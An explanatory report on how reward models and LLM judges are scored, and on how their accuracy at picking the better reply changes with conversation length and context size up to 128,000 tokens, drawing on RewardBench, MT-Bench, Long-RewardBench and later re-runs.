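# How accurately reward models and LLM judges pick the better reply as conversations grow longer

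## What reward models and LLM judges do, and how their accuracy is measured

Reward models and LLM judges are AI models that rate replies from large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, in place of human raters. Developers use the ratings to train models towards replies that people like and to rank finished models. Both uses depend on the ratings matching what people would have preferred. Researchers have checked this mostly on short exchanges, often a single question with two candidate answers. Real conversations with chatbots can run to dozens of messages and tens of thousands of words, and a rater that does well on short exchanges may not do well at that length.

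Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method used for both ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good reply, so developers collect comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and, usually, two replies, and marks the better one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, describes the next two steps. Developers copy the original language model and train the copy, which becomes the reward model, to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the original model so that the reward model gives its replies higher scores. Nobody reads those replies one by one, so a mistake that the reward model makes consistently can end up in the trained model.

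Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *REWARDBENCH 2* that the same scores are also used to filter training data and in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N replies to one prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

### How each kind of judge reaches a verdict

A scalar reward model reads the conversation so far, x, and one reply, y, and returns a single number, r(x,y). Its builders often start from an ordinary language model and replace the final layers, which predict the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. Some papers call such a model discriminative, or a classifier. The number has no unit. Training ties it to human choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

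P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose reply a scores 1.2 and reply b scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller prefers a. Training penalises the model by log(1 + e^(r(x,rejected) − r(x,chosen))), which is 0.37 if the labeller chose a and 1.17 if the labeller chose b. If the labeller chose b, the training step raises the score of b and lowers that of a. A score means little on its own because only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. To choose between two replies, one runs the model on each with the same history and picks the reply with the higher score.

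A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often with reasons. It may be a general-purpose chatbot given a judging prompt or a model trained to judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described two basic forms of judging in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains the question and both replies, and the judge must give a short explanation and then a letter indicating the first reply, the second, or a tie. In pointwise judging, which they call single answer grading, the prompt contains one reply and the judge rates it from 1 to 10. The researcher then compares the ratings.

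The number of comparisons in pairwise judging grows with the square of the number of assistants. Pointwise judging requires fewer judgments but is coarser. Malik and colleagues tried both methods on sets of four candidates and found that judges tended to give several candidates the same rating, so the researchers awarded half a point when the correct reply shared the top rating with one other. Scalar reward models rarely produce ties because their scores can take any value. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges on many-turn conversations, counts an exact tie between two scalar scores as a failure.

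Written verdicts can also be unreadable. When Zheng and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, as a pairwise judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs broke the required format, depending on the prompt. They then retrained it to select one of three labels instead of writing text, which eliminated the format errors. A decision model is a model like this retrained judge, which only selects from fixed options and writes no reasoning. A valid verdict is any output from which a choice can be read, which excludes refusals and malformed answers.

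### A ten-turn conversation

A user might plan a week of family dinners with a chatbot over ten turns, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. In turn 2, she mentions that her son is allergic to peanuts and eats with the family every night. Turns 3 to 9 cover shopping lists, oven temperatures and a lasagne. In turn 10, she asks for a noodle sauce. Two candidate replies are identical except that reply a thickens the sauce with sunflower-seed butter and reply b uses peanut butter. Reply a is plainly better, but only because of what she said about her son eight turns earlier.

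One can measure the length of that history in tokens or in turns. Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. If each turn is about 150 tokens long, the judge reads roughly 1,400 tokens before it reaches the candidate replies. This total is the context length. If the user pastes a 30,000-token cookbook into turn 5, the context length rises above 31,000 tokens, but the number of turns stays at ten. A single message containing the cookbook, the allergy and the request for a sauce would be just as long in tokens but count as one turn. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and a long enough cookbook would exceed it.

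There is reason to expect that tokens and turns strain a judge in different ways. More tokens mean more text in which to find the allergy. More turns mean more changes of speaker and more occasions for the user to revise a request. If she adds in turn 7 that her son will be away on Friday, and the noodles are for Friday, peanut butter becomes acceptable and the judge has to combine two remarks from different places. Benchmarks tend to vary one measure and let the other fall where it may: Long-RewardBench stretches the context up to 128,000 tokens, while Ramnath and colleagues select conversations by their number of human messages. (They use "turn" for a single message from either side, so the dinner conversation would have twenty turns by their count and ten human turns.)

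The preference between the two noodle sauces is a last-reply preference, a label that marks which of two final replies to the same history is better. A whole-conversation preference marks which of two complete conversations is better, and the two preferences can differ. Suppose one assistant suggests satay in turn 4, apologises when the user objects, and gets the sauce right in turn 10. Another respects the allergy for nine turns but gets the sauce wrong in turn 10. The first assistant wrote the better final reply, but reasonable labellers could disagree about which assistant held the better conversation.

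### Preference accuracy and chance

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the candidate that the reference label calls better. The highest accuracy a judge can reach depends on where the labels come from. Lambert and colleagues built much of their benchmark from pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. A good reward model should be right every time on such pairs. They also note that older test sets, which rely on annotators' opinions, have a ceiling between 60% and 70% because the annotators disagree. An accuracy of 65% could therefore be close to the maximum on one of those sets but poor on pairs in which one program has a bug.

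How much a reward model's accuracy matters depends on how it is used. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark and then used each one for best-of-N sampling. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected replies. The link was weaker in reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good trained models, and some higher-scoring ones did worse because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained.

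A judge that guesses on a single pair is right 50% of the time. Many pairwise judges also lean towards whichever reply comes first. Zheng and colleagues measured this position bias by asking GPT-3.5 each of 80 questions twice and showing judges the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. These models date from 2023, and the test was deliberately hard. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders in 98.8% of cases. Still, order could decide the outcome for the two noodle sauces, because they are nearly identical.

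The usual remedy is to run the judge twice with the candidates swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a reply as the winner only if it wins in both orders, and treat a split verdict as a tie. Ramnath and colleagues count the judge as correct only if it is right both times, which is the two-order rule. If the two votes are independent coin flips, the chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. That figure holds only for independent flips. Other judges that pay no attention to quality get different results:

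| Judge with no skill | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy averaged over orders | Accuracy under the two-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a new coin for each order | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the reply shown first | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips one coin per pair and keeps to it | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A scalar reward model with random scores belongs in the bottom row. It reads one reply at a time, so there is no order to swap and its chance level stays at 50%. This matters whenever a paper sets a scalar model beside a pairwise judge and applies the two-order rule to the judge alone: the pairwise judge then faces a stricter test. (The random baseline in *REWARDBENCH 2* is also 25%, but for an unrelated reason. There the model must find one correct reply among four.)

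The averaged figure and the two-order figure are easy to convert if one knows how often the verdicts split. Let W be the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders and T the share that it gets right in only one. Each pair produces two verdicts, so a W pair contributes two correct verdicts and a T pair contributes one. Averaged accuracy is therefore (2W + T) / 2, which equals W + T/2, or wins plus half the ties. The two-order rule keeps W and throws the rest away. (All this assumes that every verdict is valid and names one of the candidates.)

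Whether a judge's measured accuracy falls on long conversations can depend on the scoring rule. For example, a judge might be right in both orders on 70% of pairs from short conversations, right in only one order on 10%, and wrong in both on 20%. On long conversations, it might be right in both orders on 50% of pairs and in only one order on the other 50%. Its accuracy then falls from 70% to 50% under the two-order rule but stays at 75% when averaged over the orders, even though the judge has become much more sensitive to order.

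A judge's accuracy is also different from the scores it gives. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, report an assistant's result on their benchmark as the average of 160 grades. Suppose such grades average 8.5 for first replies and 6 for tenth replies. The judge may be working perfectly, and the assistant may have started to forget about peanuts. Falling accuracy means that the judge picks the wrong candidate more often, and detecting that requires labelled pairs. A judge can also fail without its scores falling. For example, a pointwise judge that rates both noodle sauces 9 out of 10 has failed to identify the better one.

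### MT-Bench and its two-turn questions

MT-Bench, a question set that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to judge replies that depend on earlier ones. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so each comparison of two assistants involves two user messages and four replies. The researchers tried two prompt designs. One split the turns into two prompts, and the other showed both complete conversations in a single prompt and asked the judge to focus on the second question.

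The split design led the judge to misread references to earlier turns. In one case, the user asked for five ways to turn famous artworks into activities for children, then requested a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was a painting by Dalí, and it wrote a plan for that painting. GPT-4, as judge, looked up the second example in assistant B's list, found the Mona Lisa, and marked assistant A down for answering the wrong question. When the judge saw each conversation whole, it could tell which list belonged to which assistant, and Zheng and colleagues found that such errors became much rarer. They support this with the worked case but give no error rates for the two designs, so the size of the gain is unknown. Cutting the history short to make a long conversation easier to judge is risky for the same reason, since a judge that never receives turn 2 of the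 dinner conversation cannot know about the allergy.

With the full-conversation prompt, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts in 85% of votes on both turns, while two humans matched each other in 81% on the first turn and 82% on the second. Those percentages exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the two assistants, which together made up about a third of the votes. With them included, agreement was 66% on both turns, against 33% for random choice among three outcomes. These results are not a strict test of last-reply preference, because each assistant's second reply followed its own first reply, so the two histories differed.

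Other common benchmarks of the time hardly went beyond two turns. Ramnath and colleagues complain that popular tests for judges stop at one or two human messages. Malik and colleagues' table of eight reward-model benchmarks compares them by number of candidates, origin of the prompts, metric and range of skills, but not by number of turns or context length.

Long conversations can have only a small effect on a reward model's final score in *RewardBench*. The score is a weighted average of five sections, and one of them, a collection of older test sets, counts half as much as each of the others, or one-ninth of the total. Lambert and colleagues mark only one of the four sets in that section, Anthropic Helpful, as multi-turn. That set makes up a quarter of the section, and so 1/36 of the final score. A reward model that got every pair in it wrong would lose less than three points out of 100.

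## Accuracy as the context grows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens

A judge can score well on *RewardBench* without reading a long document. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, which tests judges on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. In its full results, some judges become much less accurate as the context grows, one stays roughly level, and two improve. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that even strong judges do no better than chance once the context passes 4,000 tokens. In a re-run with 2026 models, one strong judge was about as accurate at 32,000 tokens as at 4,000.

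### How Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench

The benchmark has 1,900 items. In 1,000 of them, the judge picks the better of two replies, and in the other 900 it ranks two to four replies. (An appendix gives the total as 2,200, but the itemised counts add up to 1,900.) The pairs cover seven tasks: answering questions about a text (240 pairs), summarising (200), following a pattern set by examples in the context (160), safety (140), citing sources (100), code (100) and mathematics (60).

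Tang and colleagues used existing test sets for long-context language models, such as LongBench and InfiniteBench, in which each entry has a context, a question and a reference answer. Several language models answered each question, and an automatic metric scored their answers against the reference. For summaries, the metric was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference summary in the same order. In each pair, the answer with the higher score counted as the better reply, and its score was typically 40% to 80% higher than the other's.

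To get such large gaps, the researchers made many replies worse on purpose. Half of the pairs contain replies by two different models. The other half contain two replies by one model, one of them written from damaged input. The researchers might add 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text, or remove 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of the context. The method also varied with the task. For questions, they sometimes removed the documents that held the clues. For summaries, they cut off part of the source. They planted false citations in the citation tasks and corrupted intermediate steps in the mathematics problems.

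Suppose the answer to a question is on the last page of a 60,000-token annual report. A model that never received that page may still write a fluent, confident reply. The judge receives the whole report, but it can recognise the bad reply only by finding that page.

However, the labels record which reply scored higher on a metric, and no person compared the two. A good summary in unusual words can get a low ROUGE-L score and be wrongly labeled the worse reply. The deliberate damage should make such mistakes uncommon, but a perfect judge would probably still score below 100%.

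Most of the contexts are documents, such as books, articles, collections of sources and code. A typical item is more like a cookbook pasted into a single message than ten turns of planning dinners. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of context length in tokens, but tell us little about the effect of adding turns to a conversation.

### The claim about 4,000 tokens

Tang and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy "significantly drops below 50%" once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, even for judges with 70 billion parameters, and that the verdicts become close to random. They base this on a pilot with four judges. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B are general-purpose models, while Skywork-Critic-70B and Selene-Mini are models whose developers trained them to judge. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

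The pilot used two kinds of task, questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 items in each of seven length intervals. Below 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and Skywork-Critic-70B got nearly all of the single-document pairs right. By 4,000 tokens, all four judges had fallen below 50%. Accuracy then fluctuated without recovering. At 128,000 tokens, only Skywork-Critic-70B was above 50%, and only slightly, while Llama-3.3-70B got none of the reasoning pairs right.

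These results are hard to generalize. The pilot covers only two of the benchmark's seven kinds of task. With 150 items per interval, a judge that guesses at random will usually score between 42% and 58%, so a score slightly below 50% is not evidence of doing worse than chance. A score of 0% is not "near-random" either, because random guessing would get about half of the pairs right. The finished benchmark has only 17 single-document items at 4,000 tokens, so the pilot must have repeated items or used some from outside the final set.

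The same paper also has a table of accuracy by length for all 1,000 pairs. Tang and colleagues mention no second run with the candidates swapped, so the two-order rule does not apply and chance is 50%. The table below gives the percentages for ten of the judges, where 4K means about 4,000 tokens:

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
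| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Selene-Mini (8B) | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.6 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 49.6 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Nemotron-70B | 62.4 | 53.9 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
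| Hermes-3-70B | 61.4 | 42.4 | 30.1 | 20.4 | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Con-J (7B) | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |

The accuracy of Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a small model trained to judge, falls from 65.4% at 4K tokens to 0.8% at 128K. Llama-3.3-70B is the most accurate judge at 4K, with 74.9%, but falls to 36.5% at 128K. Selene-Mini stays between 51% and 59% at all lengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary model, rises from 57.9% to 80.9%, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, rises from 61.4% to 80.8%.

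These figures do not support a general collapse at 4K. Tang and colleagues ran twelve judges without giving them extra training. Nine of the twelve score above 50% at 4K and seven at 8K. After that, the count drops to four at 16K, 32K and 64K, and to three at 128K. So most of these judges do fail eventually, but for many of them the trouble starts between 8K and 16K. (The two judges missing from the table, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, score exactly zero from 16K onwards.)

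A judge's size does not predict how well it stays accurate as the context grows. Hermes-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are nearly the same size and equally accurate at 4K tokens, but at 128K their accuracy differs by 71 points. Selene-Mini has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama-3.3-70B but is more accurate at every length from 16K upwards.

A judge can score as low as 9.6% or 0.8% only by systematically preferring the worse reply or failing to return a valid verdict, because guessing would score higher. Tang and colleagues attribute scores below chance mainly to answers in the wrong format.

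### How precise the 128K figures are

Tang and colleagues do not report the number of pairs at each length, but readers can infer it from the percentages. In the 128K column, 80.9%, 36.5% and 9.6% correspond to 93, 42 and 11 correct verdicts out of 115, and almost every other figure also fits 115 pairs. Con-J's 0.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's 80.8% fit if the researchers dropped the extra decimals instead of rounding. Selene-Mini's 57.0% does not fit exactly, but all of that model's figures are whole numbers, so it may be a rounded 57.4%. The same method gives 295, 191, 146, 137 and 116 pairs for the shorter lengths, which brings the total to 1,000.

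With n pairs and an accuracy of p, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 115 pairs and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is 9.1 percentage points. The interval is roughly 74% to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 80.9%, and 28% to 45% for Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 36.5%. Selene-Mini's interval is 48% to 66%, so its result at 128K is consistent with guessing. The formula is unreliable near zero, so Con-J's interval of 0.2% to 4.8% was calculated with the Wilson method instead.

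Small samples therefore cannot explain why Gemini and Llama differ so much at 128K. They also cannot explain Gemini's rise, since its interval at 4K is about 52% to 64%, well below its interval at 128K. A longer context seems unlikely to make two replies easier to compare, so the pairs at 128K probably differ from the pairs at 4K in more than length.

### What else changes with length

Tang and colleagues list how many items of each task fall at each length. These counts cover the full set of 1,900 items, pairs and rankings together:

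| Task | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 17 | 16 | 25 | 62 | 124 | 119 |
| Other questions | 35 | 28 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 3 |
| Summaries | 162 | 83 | 54 | 31 | 47 | 52 |
| Citations | 30 | 104 | 130 | 102 | 24 | 0 |
| Safety | 107 | 12 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Following a pattern | 46 | 39 | 22 | 28 | 8 | 19 |
| Code | 25 | 59 | 7 | 18 | 26 | 62 |
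| Mathematics | 23 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| All items | 445 | 341 | 296 | 287 | 266 | 265 |

Questions about one document make up 119 of the 265 items at 128K (45%) but only 17 of the 445 at 4K (4%). The safety and citation items that are common at shorter lengths are absent at 128K. A judge that does well on question-answering items and badly on safety items would therefore appear to improve with length even if length had no effect on it.

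One can check this on the pairs alone for safety, because all 140 of the benchmark's safety items are pairs. The 295 pairs at 4K therefore include 107 safety pairs, while there are none at 32K or beyond. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 37.9% of the safety pairs right. If its accuracy on them is the same at every length, it gets about 41 of the 107 right at 4K, and about 130 of the other 188 pairs, or 69%. About half of Gemini's apparent improvement, from 57.9% to 80.9%, would then come from the absence of safety pairs at longer lengths.

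Excluding the safety pairs would instead make Qwen2.5-72B's improvement larger. It gets 73.8% of those pairs right, so without them its accuracy at 4K would drop to about 54%.

The mix of tasks also cannot fully explain Gemini's accuracy at 128K. Averaged over all lengths, Gemini gets 84.4% of the pattern pairs right, 80.0% in mathematics, 65.4% on questions, 57.5% on summaries and 37.1% on code. At most 19 of the 115 pairs at 128K are pattern pairs and at most 10 are mathematics. Even if all the others were questions, Gemini would score about 70% at its average accuracy for each task, but it scored 80.9%. Qwen2.5-72B would score about 61% with the most favourable mix, but it scored 80.8%. The pairs at 128K therefore seem to be easier for both judges than shorter pairs from the same task.

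Part of the reason may be how the researchers made the worse replies. They write that the 500 pairs with two replies by the same model are spread evenly from 16K to 128K, and the four longest bins hold about 514 pairs altogether. If this description is right, nearly all the long pairs compare a model's reply with a damaged reply by the same model, and nearly all the short pairs compare replies by two different models. The description cannot be exactly right, because half of the 140 safety pairs should also come from a single model, and only 21 safety pairs are 16K or longer. But if it is even roughly right, the kind of comparison changes between 8K and 16K, where several judges also start to fail.

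For these reasons, a trend is hard to read from any single row of the accuracy table. Comparisons within one column are much safer, because every judge faced the same pairs. On the 115 pairs at 128K, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 93 times, Llama-3.3-70B 42 times and Con-J once. If the long pairs are easier, a drop in a judge's accuracy understates how much worse it judges at long contexts.

### Judges trained on long inputs

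Tang and colleagues also trained four of the judges to handle long contexts. Correct verdicts for training were hard to get because even strong models make mistakes at these lengths. They therefore picked out the passages relevant to each question and had a strong model judge the replies from those passages alone. They then put the discarded text back around the passages until the context reached its full length. The judges learned to give the same verdict from the full context that the stronger model had given from the short one. In a further training stage, they learned to prefer verdicts that agree with the explanations accompanying them.

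The training raised accuracy much more at 128K tokens than at 4K. At 128K, Con-J rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, Qwen3-8B from 25.2% to 87.0%, Llama-3.1-8B from 49.6% to 80.9% and Selene-Mini from 57.0% to 81.7%. At 4K, the gains were between zero and 14 points. Three of the four models lost little accuracy on short inputs. On the original *RewardBench*, Con-J went from 84.4 to 84.3, while Qwen3-8B lost more, falling from 81.5 to 78.1.

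After training, all four judges were 8 to 27 points more accurate at 128K than at 4K. Like Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B, they were most accurate on the longest pairs, which is further evidence that these pairs are not very hard for a judge that can process text of that length. The results also show that a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters is large enough for the task. But some of the gain could come from the training data's similarity to the test pairs, since both combine clues, distracting text and replies from weaker models.

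### The re-run with 2026 models

All the judges in the original study are from 2025 or earlier. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on a sample of the same pairs. It is mainly about decision models, which write no reasoning, and compares 14 of them with generative judges on eleven benchmarks. The generative judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning.

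Subramanian drew up to 60 pairs per length, spread over the tasks, and removed duplicates. This left 243 pairs: 59 at 4K, 59 at 8K, 57 at 16K, 51 at 32K and 17 at 64K. The sample has no pairs at 128K. One of the decision models, Kev-4B, rejects inputs longer than 65,536 tokens, which excludes 27 of the pairs. The accuracies in the table below are for the remaining 216, with the candidates in one fixed order:

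| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | 8K to 64K together (157) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 70.1 |
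| Mercury-Decide | 79.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 70.7 | 55.6 | 70.1 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 76.3 | 71.2 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 88.9 | 66.9 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 65.6 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 | 56.7 |

Subramanian describes GPT-5.6 as staying at about 81% across the lengths. Without reasoning, it dips to 72.9% at 16K (35 out of 48 pairs), but the margin of error is nearly 13 points, so the dip could easily be chance. Its accuracy in this setting is 83.1% at 4K and 80.3% when all the longer pairs are pooled. It had to reply with only a verdict and a probability, so its accuracy doesn't depend on writing out reasons.

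Kev-4B, a small decision model with 4 billion parameters, is 78.0% accurate at 4K, which is statistically indistinguishable from every generative judge. At 8K its accuracy drops to 59.3%, a loss that Subramanian rounds to 20 points. Each figure comes from only 59 pairs, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 2 to 35 points. Pooling all the lengths beyond 4K gives firmer evidence of a drop, with accuracy of 56.7% and an interval for the loss of 8 to 34 points. Accuracy barely changes from 8K to 32K. At 64K it is 44.4%, but that is 4 of 9 pairs, too few to tell whether accuracy falls further.

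Spreading the sample over the tasks makes the lengths more comparable than in the original table, but the benchmark still lacks some tasks at some lengths. For example, it has no mathematics at 8K and no safety items from 32K on. Kev-4B's early drop might therefore come from harder tasks at 8K, but that is less likely because both versions of GPT-5.6 and Haiku were at least as accurate on the 8K pairs as on the 4K pairs.

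The stronger decision models lost less accuracy on long inputs than Kev-4B did. Jev 1.14 and pplx-decider 1.2 both reached 70.8% over all 243 pairs, close to Haiku's 73.0% and Opus's 71.8%. GPT-5.6 without reasoning reached 81.3%, 10.5 points above Jev (interval 5.8 to 15.2). Subramanian suggests retrieving or filtering the relevant passages before giving long inputs to a smaller decision model.

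Claude Opus 5.5's result is harder to explain. It scores 94.7% on JudgeBench, a test of whether judges can recognise correct answers, which is the highest figure in the study. On the long pairs, it is about 10 points behind GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Length may explain part of the gap, since Opus's accuracy falls from 79.7% at 4K tokens to 69.4% at longer lengths, but sampling error could also account for that drop. Opus may also sometimes have good reasons for disagreeing with the automatic metric, and those choices would be marked as errors. Human labels on the same pairs could settle the question.

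Length alone therefore does not prevent an accurate verdict, at least up to about 32K tokens, where the sample still has a reasonable number of pairs. The re-run provides almost no evidence at 64K, and the evidence at 128K comes only from the 2025 models.

### Long replies and long reasoning

Two other benchmarks have names similar to Long-RewardBench but test how well models judge long replies. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests judges on outputs that average more than 9,000 tokens. These tests are difficult because a judge has to assess how coherent a long document is and whether its sections contradict each other. In Long-RewardBench, the candidate replies may be short, and the difficulty is finding the evidence in the preceding context.

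In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) test whether judges can find faults in another model's reasoning about long material. Their benchmark has more than 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic peer review, labelled for violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, fairness, grounding in the source, helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge has to identify what is wrong, whereas a judge choosing between two replies can succeed by noticing one obvious flaw.

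Zhao and colleagues report that state-of-the-art judges struggle to spot subtle reasoning errors in long contexts. This makes long-context judging look harder than GPT-5.6's 81% suggests, but the finding covers long contexts as a group, so it doesn't show at what length judges start to struggle. They also trained their own judge, Judge-R1, which can search several times before it decides, and it consistently did better than judges that had to answer in a single turn.

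## Errors of judgement and failures to return a verdict

Some scores on Long-RewardBench are too low to come from guessing. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B and Gemma-2-27B each got none of the roughly 514 pairs at 16K and beyond right, while random guessing would have got about 257. OffsetBias also scored 3.0% on the question-answering pairs. Explaining these scores requires separating wrong verdicts from missing ones.

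### Accuracy as a product of two rates

If a missing verdict counts as an error, then

accuracy = P(valid verdict) × P(correct given a valid verdict)

Suppose two judges each get 48 out of 100 pairs right. The first returns a verdict on only 60 pairs, and 80% of those verdicts are correct. The second returns a verdict on every pair, but only 48% are correct, which is no better than chance. A larger context window or a simpler output format might be enough to fix the first judge's failures.

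The first judge might not reach 80% if it answered everything, because the 40 pairs it didn't judge may be harder. If it guessed at random on those, it would get about 68 out of 100 right. Its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 48 to 88.

By the same formula, a judge that answers a fifth of the pairs and guesses each time scores 10%, about the same as Hermes-3-70B at 128K (9.6%).

### The judges that scored zero

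OffsetBias and Gemma judge short exchanges competently, scoring 81.5% and 80.9% on the original *RewardBench*. On Long-RewardBench, they score 41.4% and 44.0% at 4K, about 14% each at 8K, and zero at longer lengths. If their valid verdicts had been right even half the time, at most about 1% of their outputs from 16K onwards could have been valid. Otherwise, they would have to have returned hundreds of valid verdicts that were all wrong. To do that, a judge would normally need to recognise the better reply each time and choose the other.

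The 3.0% score on question answering probably has the same cause. Fewer than a fifth of the benchmark's question-answering items are 4K or 8K long, so a judge that gets nothing right beyond 8K must do badly on the task overall.

The most likely explanation is that the longer inputs did not fit into the two models' context windows. This is an inference, because Tang and colleagues do not give the size of either window or explain how their software handled inputs that were too long.

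### Malformed verdicts and contradictory explanations

Tang and colleagues inspected the judges' outputs and described two common kinds of failure. In one, the judge departs from the required format or gives a verdict that ignores the context. In the noodle sauce example, it might write out a recipe instead of choosing, or choose on texture and never mention the allergy. In the other, the verdict contradicts the judge's own explanation. The judge might explain that peanut butter would endanger the son and then pick the reply with the peanut sauce.

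Only malformed outputs lower the share of valid verdicts. A verdict that ignores the context or contradicts its explanation can still be read, so it lowers accuracy on valid verdicts. But if the explanation supports the right reply and the verdict names the wrong one, the judge has interpreted the conversation correctly. Tang and colleagues conclude that the judges have the basic ability to evaluate long inputs but may fail because they don't follow the context and instructions or because their verdicts contradict their explanations. They give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how many of the errors have these causes.

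The benchmark's ranking task provides stronger evidence of formatting trouble. Skywork-Critic-8B gets between 49% and 60% of the pairs right, depending on the task, but scores 0% on the 300 items that ask for a ranking of two replies, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking two replies is the same decision as choosing between them, so the model, which was trained to name a winner, most plausibly scored zero because it did not produce a ranking in the required form.

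The first training stage produced most of the improvement at 128K, about 63 of the 73 points that Con-J gained and 43 of Qwen3-8B's 62. This stage trained the judges both to keep to the format and to attend to the relevant passages, so its gains cannot be credited to format alone. The rest of the improvement came from the second stage, which targeted contradictory explanations.

Correct format seems easier to learn than correct judgement. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to imitate a panel discussion, with separate rewards for correct format and correct verdicts. Format compliance levelled off after about 50 training steps, while the verdicts were still becoming more accurate. The training data came from ordinary chatbot conversations, so the same may not hold at 128K.

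Long-RewardBench's scores don't show how much each kind of failure contributes to a low score. Tang and colleagues give one point for the right choice and zero for anything else, and they report neither the number of invalid outputs nor a second run with the replies swapped. A low score could therefore include the effects of missing verdicts, a consistent preference for the worse reply, and position bias. A judge that always picks the first reply would score 0% if the better reply always came second, and the paper does not report how often the better reply came first.

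### Unanswered pairs in the 2026 re-run

Subramanian also counts missing verdicts as errors but reports how many there were. For five of the decision models, this allows the two rates to be separated:

| Decision model | Pairs answered, of 243 | Accuracy on answered pairs | Accuracy on all pairs | Why verdicts were missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 151 (62%) | 73.8% | 45.9% | Mostly its 32K context window |
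| Microsoft Decision-1 | 157 (65%) | 70.4% | 45.5% | Mostly its 32K context window |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 221 (91%) | 70.1% | 63.8% | Limits on the rate of requests |
| Kev-4B | 216 (89%) | 62.5% | 55.6% | Inputs over 65,536 tokens |
| Clef-flash | 171 (70%) | 43.9% | 30.9% | Inputs too long for the service |

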